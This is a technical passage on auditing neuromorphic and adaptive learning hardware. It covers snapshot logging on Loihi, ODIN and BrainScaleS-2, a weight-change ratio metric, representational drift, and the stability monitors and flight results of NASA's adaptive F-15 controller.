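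Some chips use random numbers in ordinary arithmetic, so two identical chips with identical inputs can end up with different weights. Intel's Loihi rounds its weights at random to 8-bit whole numbers in steps of two, as *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024) explains. A calculated weight of 100.5 becomes 102 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise, which averages to 100.5. The chip also rounds its traces of recent spikes at random, according to *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020). Replay still works if the device records the seed, the number from which a generator produces its whole random sequence. Without the seed, the auditor needs the log of updates.

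An operator could edit these records, so they should carry hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash. If every record includes the hash of the one before it, altering an old record breaks all the later links. The device can send its newest hash to the auditor every hour, so that nobody can rewrite the earlier history unnoticed. Hashes don't prove that a record was true when the device wrote it. To protect that step, Kashif and colleagues suggest that future chips could include secure enclaves for audit logs, areas that the rest of the system cannot alter.

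### Storage for one small chip

ODIN is a digital research chip that learns by a local rule. It has 256 neurons and 256 × 256 = 65,536 connections, each stored in 4 bits, according to *A 0.086-mm² 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor* (2018). A snapshot of all the connections therefore takes 32,768 bytes, less than a small photograph. The snapshot must also include the neurons' states, but these add little.

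Only three of the four bits store the connection's weight. The fourth switches learning on or off for that connection, as *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) notes. A snapshot that omitted this bit would mislead an auditor, because two chips with the same weights but different learning bits would behave alike at first and then diverge as learning continued.

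The yearly totals below assume 1,000 input events per second, two weight changes per event and 8 bytes for each logged event or change.

| Record | Frequency | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of all connections | Hourly | 287 MB |
| Hash of 32 bytes | Hourly | 0.3 MB |
| Input events | 1,000 per second | 252 GB |
| Weight changes | 2,000 per second | 505 GB |

The inputs take up much more storage than the weights. In ODIN's own demonstration, ten neurons were trained on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, each 16 pixels square, and the network then classified 84.5% of test digits correctly. At one byte per pixel, the images take up 1.5 MB, about 1,200 times as much as the 2,560 trained connections.

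A sensible compromise is to keep hourly snapshots for the life of the device and the last 30 days of raw inputs, with the inputs taking about 21 GB. To rebuild any moment in that month, the auditor loads the last snapshot before it and replays at most an hour of inputs, or 29 MB. For older decisions, the auditor has only the nearest hourly state. On larger chips, snapshots take up a larger share of the storage, but keeping them hourly is still practical. Loihi, for example, has 33 MB of on-chip memory in total (*Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, 2024), so copying all of it every hour would take about 290 GB per year.

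The log has to include the auditor's own tests, because test inputs can also change the system. *THOR* (2022) describes a later chip based on ODIN in which every input event influences online learning.

### What a digital chip lets an auditor read

On Loihi 2, the current version of Intel's chip, each connection stores a delay and a tag as well as a weight, and the learning engine also uses traces of recent activity on both sides of the connection, as *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes. Each weight takes up at most 8 bits, according to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026). All of these values are digital, so the auditor can ask for an exact copy of each.

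It's simpler to take snapshots just after a weight update than in the middle of a learning epoch. The learning engine updates the weights once per epoch, which lasted 20 time steps in the 2025 experiment. If a reward signal arrives early in the epoch, the receiving neuron holds it until the end. A mid-epoch copy would need to include that held signal and all the traces.

The auditor also needs the rule that the chip is running. On Loihi it has the form

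Δw = Σ_k C_k Π_l V_kl,

where each V is a signal such as a spike or a trace and each C is a constant. The programmer chooses the terms, and a record of them shows exactly which signals the rule uses. A description in a paper or manual is no substitute. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, the full rule, with learning rates that adapt, runs only in simulation. The chip runs a simplified version that writes each stored pattern once, when it first assigns a neuron to it. An auditor who replayed the published rule would get the wrong weights even if every input record were perfect.

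### What an analogue chip lets an auditor read

BrainScaleS-2, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, computes with continuously changing voltages and currents but stores its weights digitally. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes an early version in which each connection stores a 6-bit weight and a 6-bit label, and has an analogue sensor that measures how closely the sender's and receiver's spikes coincide. An auditor can therefore copy the weights from this chip, even though it computes with analogue signals.

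An auditor also needs to record the labels. A connection responds only to spikes that carry its label, so changing the label connects it to a different sender. An auditor who compared only the weights could miss a complete rewiring. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes a design in which the processor that runs the learning rule can also reconfigure every other part of the chip during an experiment.

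Replay is the main difficulty, because the voltages and sensor readings vary slightly from run to run and the same inputs need not produce the same weight changes. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) describes converters that turn these readings and voltages into numbers for the learning processor. If the device logs those numbers, an auditor can rerun the processor's program on them and check each weight change, even though the analogue activity is gone.

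The auditor also has to know which program ran with which network. *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, 2024) introduces software that describes the network, the experiment and the learning rule together. Earlier work on the platform described them separately. The software is meant to make experiments easier to write, but a single description is also easier to hash and archive.

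### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose a much smaller record. They write that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever the learning rule updates a connection. Sampling the flags every N inferences gives

weight-change ratio = weights modified in the window / total number of weights.

They interpret a low, steady ratio as a sign that the model is mostly frozen, and a sudden jump as a sign of adaptation, a change in the inputs or possible tampering. An operator could publish the ratio without revealing any weights, and could slow the system down if the ratio rose too far.

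To match this definition, each connection needs its own flag, which stays set until the chip reads and clears it. A million connections would need 125 kilobytes of flags. A single counter would take less space, but it would count one weight that changed a hundred times as a hundred weights.

Any published figure also has to include the length of the window. Suppose each weight has a 0.1% chance of changing at each inference, independently of the others. The share of weights that change at least once is then about 10% over 100 inferences, 63% over 1,000 and nearly 100% over 10,000, even though the system changes at the same speed in all three cases.

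Kashif and colleagues name no chip that raises such a flag. The features described above for Loihi 2, ODIN and BrainScaleS-2 don't include one either, although a manufacturer's manual might describe one. An auditor who can take snapshots doesn't need the flag, because comparing two snapshots shows how many weights differ. That count leaves out any weight that changed and then changed back.

They cite *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for neuromorphic systems, in connection with the weight-change ratio, but the first version does not include this ratio among its metrics for algorithms. Those metrics cover accuracy, memory use, zero weights, inactive units, operations per run and how often the model has to run. Yik and colleagues invite the community to add measures for particular kinds of system, so the ratio could be added.

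One of their experiments shows why it would need careful reading. A network that had learned 100 spoken words was taught 100 more in ten sessions, each covering ten words with five recordings per word. The researchers doubled the network's vocabulary by changing only the weights of its final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a word. Accuracy on the new words averaged about 80% for the conventional network, compared with zero for a frozen copy.

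### Ten changes and 200,000 changes

A hypothetical network with one million connections illustrates the problem precisely. It has 99,999 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and ten middle units, each of which computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. One output unit multiplies each middle unit's value by a weight of 0.1 and adds the results. The network answers "yes" if the total is positive. For one particular set of input values, every middle unit has the value 1, so the total is 1 and the answer is "yes".

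Reversing the signs of the ten output weights changes 10 in a million of the network's weights, or 0.001%, but reverses its answer to every input.

Now suppose 200,000 weights between the inputs and the middle units each change by 0.0001, up or down at random. The ratio is 20%, but the changes mostly cancel. The total typically moves by about 0.004, and the answer is still yes.

Recording the size of the changes helps to separate these cases. The usual measure, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.63 for the ten reversed weights and 0.045 for the 200,000 small changes. But size alone is not enough, because many small changes can add up. If each of the 200,000 changes has the opposite sign to its input, every middle unit's value drops by 20,000 × 0.0001 = 2, and the answer becomes no.

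| Change | Weight-change ratio | Size of change | Total for the chosen input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten output weights reversed | 0.001% | 0.63 | From 1 to −1 |
| 200,000 small random changes | 20% | 0.045 | Stays near 1 |
| 200,000 small changes against the input | 20% | 0.045 | From 1 to −1 |

The last case is the main concern in a local learner, because under a Hebbian rule repeated inputs push many weights in a consistent direction.

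The auditor can tell all three cases apart by also measuring the functional effect. To calculate it, the auditor multiplies each weight change by the slope of the total with respect to that weight, then adds up the products. The result is −2 in the first and third cases and about ±0.004 in the second. The calculation is exact here because only one layer changes at a time. When several layers change at once, the auditor can run the old and new snapshots on the same inputs and compare the answers.

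A test set without the targeted input would miss the changes in the third case, because they hardly affect the total for an unrelated input.

Evidence from simulated networks also suggests that the number of updates is a poor guide to what a system has learned. *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (Aguiar and Hennig, 2024) compares a standard model, which updates its weights once every 500 steps, with one in which each neuron updates when its activity passes a threshold and then pauses. Most neurons ended up with practically identical incoming weights in the two models, but during training the number of updated connections rose in the standard model and fell slightly in the other. An auditor who took a fall in this number as a sign of settling would have judged the two models differently despite their nearly identical outcomes.

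The ratio is most useful when it should be zero. For example, if an operator says that learning is off, a single flag disproves the claim.

### Representational drift

Auditors sometimes want to know what a system has registered internally, as well as what it does. They can fit a probe, a simple formula that estimates a feature of the input from the activity of internal units. A probe that worked at approval may later fail even though the system still behaves correctly, because different units have gradually come to carry the information. This is called representational drift.

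Neuroscientists were the first to find representational drift, in which the tuning of single neurons keeps changing even in a constant environment, long after the brain has formed a good representation (*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*). In *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023) attribute the drift to noise in learning, which keeps moving the network among many sets of weights that serve it equally well.

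Their network receives an input x and settles on a response y that satisfies My = Wx. W holds the connections from the inputs, and M holds the connections through which the output units inhibit one another. After each input, the weights change by

ΔW = η (y xᵀ − W)
ΔM = η (y yᵀ − M),

where η is the learning rate. The update to W is Hebbian. Qin and colleagues call the update to M anti-Hebbian because stronger joint activity leads to stronger inhibition. Both updates are local even by the strict definition.

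This rule implicitly optimizes an objective, which is to match the similarity between any two responses to the similarity between their inputs. Similarity here means the dot product (multiply matching entries and add). Rotating all the responses together leaves every dot product unchanged, so infinitely many solutions are equally good.

Qin and colleagues added random noise to every weight update and let a trained network with ten inputs and three outputs keep learning. The response to any one input wandered over the surface of a sphere, but the table of similarities was almost identical after 50,000 steps. They derived the speed of the drift as

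D ≈ ¼ η σ² Σ 1/λ_i²,

where σ² is the strength of the noise and each λ_i is the variance of one of the input patterns that the network represents. In their example these variances were 4.5, 3.5 and 1. The weakest pattern contributes 88% of the sum, so the codes for faint signals can move much faster than the rest.

In a second version, whose units cannot have negative activity, individual units responded to particular places on a track, as some neurons in the hippocampus do. The model's objective would be expected to produce stable similarities, so the comparison with animals matters more. In recordings from mice, the places that two neurons responded to tended to shift in the same direction by the next day if they were close together, and in opposite directions if they were far apart. The model reproduced this pattern, but units that drifted independently did not.

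#### Inputs that the network ignores

Drift can occur without faulty or noisy hardware. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that even without added noise, inputs the network had learned to ignore could cause drift. The first test used a version of Oja's rule with 50 inputs and 30 outputs. After the network had learned the 30 strongest patterns, Pashakhanloo kept presenting inputs from the same source. The network still represented the right patterns, but its responses rotated, and they rotated faster when the ignored part of the input varied more or had more dimensions.

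The cause is the same effect that made most test queries shift the settled beam unit's weights. An input that contains both relevant and irrelevant patterns causes a small error, while an input with only one kind changes nothing. The small errors accumulate into a slow rotation.

For equally strong relevant patterns with variance 1 and weak irrelevant ones with variance λ, the drift rate per input is approximately

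D ≈ η³ λ² (m − 1)(n − m) / 8,

where n is the number of inputs and m the number of outputs. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts this kind of drift to an eighth. It only halves the drift from noise in the weights, such as random rounding might cause. With one output, m − 1 is zero, so the beam unit fluctuates around its resting point but doesn't drift in this way.

Pashakhanloo found that drift had the same dependence on irrelevant inputs in the type of network Qin and colleagues used and in two networks that learn by gradient descent, so drift is not unique to local rules. The formulas apply to linear networks with small learning rates and unchanging input statistics, although one simulated nonlinear network also drifted faster with more irrelevant variation.

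Researchers have not settled which source of drift dominates in brains. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, mice wore goggles that limited the orientations they saw. The goggles affected the direction of the drift but not its size, and in a network model, unstable connections accounted for most of the drift. Strong signals can drift too. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* found that drift in the same brain area mainly followed the most active directions, and that the most active neurons tended to become less active. On a chip, an auditor can find the source directly by running one copy with random rounding and one without.

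### A code that turns by 90 degrees

Suppose two internal units respond to stimulus A with (1, 0) and to stimulus B with (0, 1). A probe that outputs A whenever the first unit's activity is above 0.5 is correct for both stimuli.

The code then drifts anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so the response to A becomes (0, 1) and the response to B becomes (−1, 0). Each response still has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the similarities are unchanged. But the first unit's activity is now 0 for A and −1 for B, and the probe no longer reports A for either stimulus. If the code turns clockwise instead, the response to A becomes (0, −1) and the response to B becomes (1, 0). The probe then reports A only when the stimulus is B.

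The system may still work as before. If the connection that leads to its action has also turned, so that it reads the second unit after the anticlockwise drift, A and B still lead to the same actions, and only the auditor's probe is out of date. An alarm based on this probe would be false, and the absence of an alarm would not show that the system is working.

### What to monitor and when to refit a probe

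For these reasons, the auditor should monitor the system's behaviour and the similarities between its responses to different inputs, not the activity of individual units. Both require a fixed set of reference inputs, chosen when the system is approved. At each check, the auditor loads the latest snapshot into a copy with learning switched off, runs the reference inputs, and compares the table of similarities and the final answers with those of the reference version. Qin and colleagues measured similarities in the same way, with the weights frozen at two different times.

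Probes need refitting more often when responses drift faster. In Pashakhanloo's model, the average match between a response and its original version starts at 1. For a network with 50 inputs, 30 outputs, a learning rate of 0.025 and an irrelevant variance of 0.1, the match falls at first by about 0.0000113 with each input received. It reaches 0.95 after about 4,400 inputs, or a little over an hour at one input per second. With half the learning rate, this takes about 35,000 inputs.

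These figures come from the formula, not from a trial of any refitting schedule, so they are only a starting point. In use, the auditor should score the old probe on labelled reference inputs at each check and refit it when its accuracy falls below a preset limit. Drift behaves like a random walk, so halving the angle of drift allowed before a refit cuts the time between refits to about a quarter.

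Refitting a probe can also hide a real loss of information. Auditors should fit the new probe on half of the reference inputs and test it on the rest, where it should match the original probe's accuracy at approval. If it can't, the information has disappeared or taken a form that a simple probe cannot read, and drift in the sense used here does not explain the drop in accuracy.

Stable similarities can mislead an auditor in the opposite direction, by hiding a change in behavior. When the ten output weights of the million-connection network change sign, its middle units respond exactly as before, so the similarities between their responses stay the same. The similarities between the final totals also stay the same, because reversing the sign of two numbers doesn't change their product. Yet every decision is reversed, which an auditor can detect with a single reference input whose correct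 answer is known.

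## Checking the update rule with stability monitors

A test on reference inputs covers only one snapshot of the system, so an auditor can also examine the update rule, which usually stays the same while the parameters change. A proof that the rule always keeps the weights within certain limits also covers states the system has not reached yet. Researchers working with NASA tried to combine such proofs with live monitoring on an F-15 fighter whose controller learned in flight.

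### Three kinds of stability

Let x_t be the gap between the weights at step t and a resting point, where the average update is zero. The resting point is stable in the sense of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov if weights that start close to it stay close to it. In symbols, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|x_0| < δ ⇒ |x_t| < ε for every later t.

The resting point is asymptotically stable if it is stable and x_t shrinks to zero from every starting point close enough to it. It is globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and x_t shrinks to zero from every starting point. A marble at the bottom of a frictionless bowl is stable because a small push makes it roll back and forth without climbing far. With friction, it is asymptotically stable, and if the bowl also had no rim, it would be globally asymptotically stable.

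Nobody can follow every possible path, so Lyapunov's direct method looks for a single number V that behaves like the marble's energy:

V(0) = 0
V(x) > 0 for every other x nearby
V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) ≤ 0.

If V and the rule are continuous, such a Lyapunov function proves stability. If V also falls strictly at every step that starts away from zero, it proves asymptotic stability. Global asymptotic stability requires these conditions to hold everywhere and V to grow without limit as x does.

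The requirement that V grow without bound as x moves away from zero is easy to overlook. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, the paper by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues that describes the monitors for the F-15, leaves it out when defining global asymptotic stability. Its definition requires only that V be positive away from zero and tend to zero from every starting point. Consider a rule that doubles x at every step, with V = x²/(1 + x⁴). As x runs from 10 to 20 to 40, V falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 to 0.0006, so the definition would count the system as stable even though x grows without limit. A squared distance meets the missing requirement, but an auditor should check that any V a supplier offers does too.

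The two-sensor unit gives a short calculation. While the beam bends, one of the unit's resting points is w* = (0.71, −0.71), where it reports the difference between the gauges. Let V be the squared distance |w − w*|². Starting halfway between sum and difference, at (1, 0), and applying the average update at a learning rate of 0.1 gives

| Step | Weights | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.59 |
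| 1 | (1.00, −0.10) | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.99, −0.20) | 0.34 |
| 3 | (0.97, −0.29) | 0.24 |

V keeps falling, and w* is asymptotically stable for the average update. It isn't globally stable, because a unit that starts at (−0.71, 0.71), which is also a resting point, never reaches w*.

A single input can raise V even though the average update does not. If the unit is exactly at w* and receives the input (1, 0), V rises from 0 to 0.0025. A monitor that raised an alarm at every rise would never stop raising alarms, so it has to average over many inputs or tolerate small values of V.

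### The network in the F-15

NASA ran the Intelligent Flight Control System project to develop a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. The project's first learning controller depended on stability and control derivatives, which measure how much the forces and turning moments on the aircraft change when, for example, the nose rises or a tail surface moves.

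Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes three sources for these numbers. A fixed network, trained before flight, supplied baseline values. An identification algorithm estimated the true values from flight data and passed on their differences from the baseline. The Dynamic Cell Structure network learned those differences in flight so that it could recall them when the aircraft returned to similar conditions.

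The Dynamic Cell Structure is a self-organizing map that builds its own neighbourhoods. In Kohonen's map the designer fixes which units are neighbours, whereas here the units form and lose links as data arrive. Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, set out the steps for each input v:

1. Find the neuron whose weights are closest to v, and the second closest.
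2. Set the link between these two neurons to its full strength of 1. Every other link shrinks by a constant factor, and a link that becomes too weak disappears. This is the Hebbian part, because it links units that respond to the same input.
3. Move the winner towards the input by ε_b(v − w_b), and each neuron with a link to the winner by the smaller amount ε_n(v − w_j). This is Kohonen's rule.

The network can also add neurons as it grows.

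Suppose three neurons have the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with links between neighbours, and the input is 0.6. The second neuron is closest to the input and the third is next closest, so the link between them goes to 1. If the other link had a strength of 0.5, a shrinking factor of 0.9 reduces it to 0.45. With learning rates of ε_b = 0.1 for the winner and ε_n = 0.01 for its neighbours, the weights become 0.204, 0.51 and 0.897. If the first and second neurons went long enough without being the two closest to an input, their link would vanish and the first neuron would no longer move when the second wins.

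Each update uses the input, the neuron's own weights and a signal about which neurons ranked first and second. Finding those two requires comparing all the neurons, so the rule is local only if the result of that comparison is an allowed signal.

### Monitoring the data, the learning and the output

Liu and colleagues place their first monitor on the incoming data. A conventional classifier would need examples of every failure, which nobody can supply for an aircraft. Support vector data description needs only examples of normal flight. In its simplest form, it finds the smallest sphere that contains them and treats anything outside as novel. If a is the centre and R the radius, the detector accepts a new point z when

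|z − a|² ≤ R².

Suppose a detector has three normal readings, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.5). The smallest circle around them has its centre at (1, 0) and a radius of 1. Only the first two readings lie on the boundary, and the centre is their average, so the detector can discard the third. A new reading at (1, 1.2) falls outside the circle and is classed as novel. A reading at (1, −0.9) falls inside and passes, although nothing like it occurred in normal flight.

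To get a tighter boundary, the method replaces each dot product with exp(−|x − y|²/s²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. This lets the boundary bend around the data. How tightly it fits depends on the width s and the tolerated distance, and Liu and colleagues say the threshold needs testing in each application.

The detector also has to be fast. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced the computation it needs for n points from order n³ to order n^(3/2) log n. For 800 points, this cuts the computation by a factor in the thousands, ignoring constants.

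A novelty detector that filters a learner's input can do harm, though, because a damaged aircraft produces novel data that the network has to learn from. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) therefore use the degree and duration of the novelty to separate passing disturbances, which the detector filters out, from lasting failures.

The second monitor tracks the learning itself. Liu and colleagues constructed four functions that compare distances within the network with distances in the data it is learning. They respond to different parts of the learning, including how the neurons move and how their links change. An engineer can watch four curves instead of several dozen. Mathematical proofs, such as those in Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues (2003), *Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control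 System*, can identify conditions in which engineers may switch the monitor off to save computing power.

Liu and colleagues call these functions "Lyapunov-like", and the qualification matters. A Lyapunov function never rises, whereas these are meant to jump when the data change. (The standard self-organizing map has no single energy function in any case, and there is no reason to expect that movable links would supply one.)

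A third monitor, the validity index, measures confidence in each output using statistics the network collects while it adapts. According to Liu, it identifies regions where the data are sparse or the network has not learned enough. The stability monitors work only when the network trains on a new data point in every control cycle. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* finds them ineffective when the network trains on a buffer of stored data, and uses the validity index there instead.

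### Two simulated failures

Liu and colleagues tested the first two monitors on data from an F-15 simulator. They drew the boundary of normal flight from 800 points recorded over 40 seconds. Each failure run lasted 10 seconds, or 200 frames at 20 frames per second, with the failure at frame 100. In one run, the left stabilator, a tail surface that controls both pitch and roll, stuck at +3 degrees. In the other, the aileron on the right wing lost half its surface.

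The novelty measure was highest after frame 100 in both runs. The damaged aileron pushed the data further outside the boundary than the stuck stabilator did, which fits Liu and colleagues' judgement that the aileron damage was the more serious failure.

The four learning monitors showed no prominent spikes before the stabilator failed, then a large spike at frame 100. They returned almost to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, but took longer after the aileron damage. Liu and colleagues place little confidence in the network's output during a spike, because the network has not yet learned to represent the new data. They read the return towards zero as a sign that the network has adapted to the failure.

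Two runs with one abrupt failure each demonstrate the method but are too few to measure its reliability or establish a false-alarm rate. They also don't show whether the monitors would detect damage that grows slowly. The normal data came from a single run, so an ordinary manoeuvre that did not occur in those 40 seconds might look novel.

#### What an auditor could read from the network

Darrah and colleagues tried a different check on the same type of network, turning a snapshot of it into if-then statements. For each neuron, their program collects the inputs it won and records the smallest and largest value of every variable. One statement from simulated flight data covers speeds from Mach 0.739 to 0.774 and altitudes from about 20,271 to 21,234 feet, among other conditions, and gives a range for each derivative the network had learned under those conditions.

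An auditor can compare these ranges with the written requirements. This could expose a bad start, such as one where the first two neurons begin at zero and the network then covers conditions outside the aircraft's permitted range. But the statements are only approximate, because they put a box around regions that are not box-shaped. On a standard set of 150 iris flowers, they agreed with the network 82% of the time. Darrah and colleagues had not yet decided how to measure accuracy on flight data. The statements also go out of date as quickly as any other reading of a snapshot, although a series of them would show the direction in which the network was changing.

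### Who supplied the answers

The F-15's network organized itself only in part. Competitive and Hebbian rules set the positions of its neurons and the links between them without labels. The values it was supposed to recall came from the identification algorithm, which compared its own estimates with the baseline. Williams adds that the algorithm marked each estimate as valid or invalid, and that the network learned only from the valid ones. The algorithm was a central supervisor in the sense used here, even though it was a program. An auditor could check the network's outputs against those estimates, which the owner of the two-sensor unit cannot do.

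Before test flights in 1999, engineers trained the fixed baseline network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake only after the flights. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team decided not to retrain the network, which left a real error for the learning components to detect.

The Dynamic Cell Structure learned during flights in the summer of 2003, but its outputs went to recorders and the control room, not to the flight controller. In one 15-second manoeuvre, its value for a pitch derivative matched the baseline until the first valid estimate arrived after about 4 seconds. It then followed the estimates and smoothed them.

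Two such manoeuvres gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the baseline value, for the derivative that describes how strongly a raised nose turns the aircraft in pitch. The corrections for another derivative were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When Williams put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted handling improved from the second standard quality level to the first.

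That improvement is good evidence for the identification algorithm, because Williams calculated the corrections by averaging the algorithm's valid estimates. It is much weaker evidence for the self-organizing network, because the simulator did not use the network's outputs. Williams described the flights as preparation for a phase in which the network would feed the controller, but the next phase, in 2006, used a different kind of network.

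### The controller with a proof

The second-generation network acted directly on the controls. It had no map and no neighbourhoods. Each weight w multiplied one input b, such as the angle of attack or a pilot's command, and the network added the products to the control signal. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the difference between that response and the real one produced a learning signal Z. Each weight then changed at the rate

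−G(Z b + L|Z| w),

where G sets the speed of learning and L the strength of a forgetting term.

This rule uses the weight, its own input and a broadcast error, so it is local under the permissive definition. It is also supervised, because the reference model supplies the right answer at every moment. An auditor can't treat the rule's track record as evidence about learning without a teacher, but can use it to test how reliable a stability proof is in operation.

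Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, report that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed bounds on both the tracking error and the weights. The bound on the weights is easy to derive. Suppose that b always lies between −B and B, and let V = w²/2. Its rate of change is

−G(Z b w + L|Z| w²) ≤ −G|Z||w|(L|w| − B).

When |w| exceeds B/L, the right-hand side is negative or zero, so V cannot grow. With B = 1 and L = 0.5, a weight that starts between −2 and 2 stays in that range.

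The bound only rules out runaway weights. The weights would obey the same limit even if Z were random noise instead of a sensible error signal.

#### What the pilots found

In the 2006 flights, the team either changed how the canards moved, which made the aircraft less stable, or locked the left stabilator. Burken and colleagues report that the network generally improved pitch performance significantly after the canard failures. The results with a locked stabilator were mixed.

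*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes those flights. Two pilots flew close behind another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). The network usually improved the pitch response, but it introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other. One pilot rated the sideways handling 7 in two of the three failure cases with the network on. The same pilot had rated fine tracking 3 or 4 with the network off.

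Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the odd roll response mainly to a weight that fed roll information into the pitch controls. In their model of the aircraft, a second weight in the roll network could have compensated by moving from −0.15 to −0.5, but it didn't move because the designers had added a dead zone, a range of small errors that the network ignores. To prevent constant adjustment, they had set the dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres. The roll errors stayed inside it even during the oscillation.

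The roll network's weights hardly changed during the tracking task, so a monitor that only checked whether they had settled would have detected no problem while the pilot struggled with the oscillation.

The pilots were learning too. Without the network, one pilot's rating of fine tracking with the locked stabilator improved from 5 on the first attempt to 3 on a later day. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that pilots had unconsciously started pushing the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. An auditor who compared one pilot's first flight without the network to a later flight using it might credit the network with the pilot's improvement.

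#### A fault visible in the rule

Burken and colleagues found another fault that an auditor could have spotted by reading the update rule. One of the network's inputs was the output of the ordinary error-correcting controller. This input and the learning signal both came from the tracking error, so they usually had the same sign. If b is roughly kZ, with k positive, the first part of the update is −GkZ², which pushes the weight in one direction whatever the sign of the error. Delays in the system made this worse by causing tracking errors that the network could not remove. These errors pushed the weight further, and the resulting high gain caused oscillations that produced more error.

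The team removed that input, simplified the dead zones, slowed the learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made the weights decay. With the stabilator locked in its neutral position, the average rating for fine tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with the redesigned one. In one type of rolling manoeuvre, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7. Burken and colleagues caution that definitive pilot ratings would need more data, but the tracking measurements are consistent with the ratings.

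The bounds on the tracking error and weights applied to both the first design and its replacement. An auditor could not use them to determine which of the two would make the aircraft harder to fly, because an oscillation of limited size is still bounded.

#### When the monitor reacts too late

Some of the project's other monitors tracked the aircraft rather than the learning. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (2009), Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a faulty network that suddenly commanded full pitch-up. A fixed limit switched the network off when the acceleration reached 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so that monitor didn't act.

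The team then monitored the network's commands instead of their consequences. The new limiter allowed rapid changes within a moving window, slowed any command that kept moving in one direction, and signaled the network to stop learning. The peak fell to about 2.3 g. When a system can do damage faster than a monitor can respond, an auditor should check both when the alarm sounds and how far the system can go afterward.

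Larson and colleagues also report a test of the redesigned controller on an undamaged aircraft. Four of the yaw network's weights were still growing when the test ended, though they stayed far below 1 and had little effect. The test was too short to show whether these weights were slowly approaching a resting point or would have kept growing up to the theoretical limit.

### Confidence in an output

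The second-generation network also had a counterpart to the validity index, a confidence interval around its output that Gupta, Guenther and colleagues calculated from the probable range of its weights. In a simulation, the interval was narrow before a canard failure, widened sharply afterwards, and became much narrower again as the network adapted.

This measures how precisely the network has determined its correction, not whether the correction helps. In separate simulations, Gupta and colleagues found that the network reduced the initial disturbance when the canards failed in one direction but made essentially no difference when they failed in the other.

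### What the guarantees assume

Proving that the weights stay bounded required only bounded inputs and a forgetting term. Proving a bound on tracking error is much harder because the proof must cover the aircraft as well as the network. Such proofs typically assume that some fixed set of weights would correct the aircraft to within a known error, that the pilot's commands are bounded, and that the control surfaces can carry out the controller's commands without delay.

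The F-15 severely tested some of these assumptions. Burken and colleagues put the delay between the network and the flight computer at four or five frames of 12.5 milliseconds each, or about 50 to 63 milliseconds in total. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that the larger stabilator failures left the remaining surfaces closer to their limits of travel, and so more likely to reach them in a large manoeuvre. An auditor who receives a proof should list its assumptions and check each one against measurements from the finished machine.

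Many proofs also assume that learning is continuous, but software learns in discrete steps. Near the two-sensor unit's resting point, each average update multiplies a small error in the length of w by 1 − 6η, where η is the learning rate, so the error shrinks only if η is below one third. At a rate of 0.4, the error changes sign and grows by 40% at each step, even though the continuous version of the rule is stable at any rate.

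Noise weakens the conclusion further. When inputs keep disturbing the weights, a proof can show V falling only while it is above some level. The weights then enter a region around the resting point and stay there, which control engineers call ultimate boundedness. The size of this region matters to an auditor, and a cautious proof may give one so large that it includes unacceptable states.

Control theorists have strengthened these results in two ways. Some have designed neural controllers that, for some classes of uncertain system, provably bring the system to its target state, not just to a region around it. Others use software to verify stability within a bounded set of conditions. The resulting certificate can also be checked while the controller runs, since a violation means the controller has departed from the mathematical model. Both approaches depend on a description of the machine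 and its surroundings. An adaptive controller is most needed when a failure changes the machine in a way that the description excludes, but in that case the proof no longer applies.

### Stable at the wrong answer

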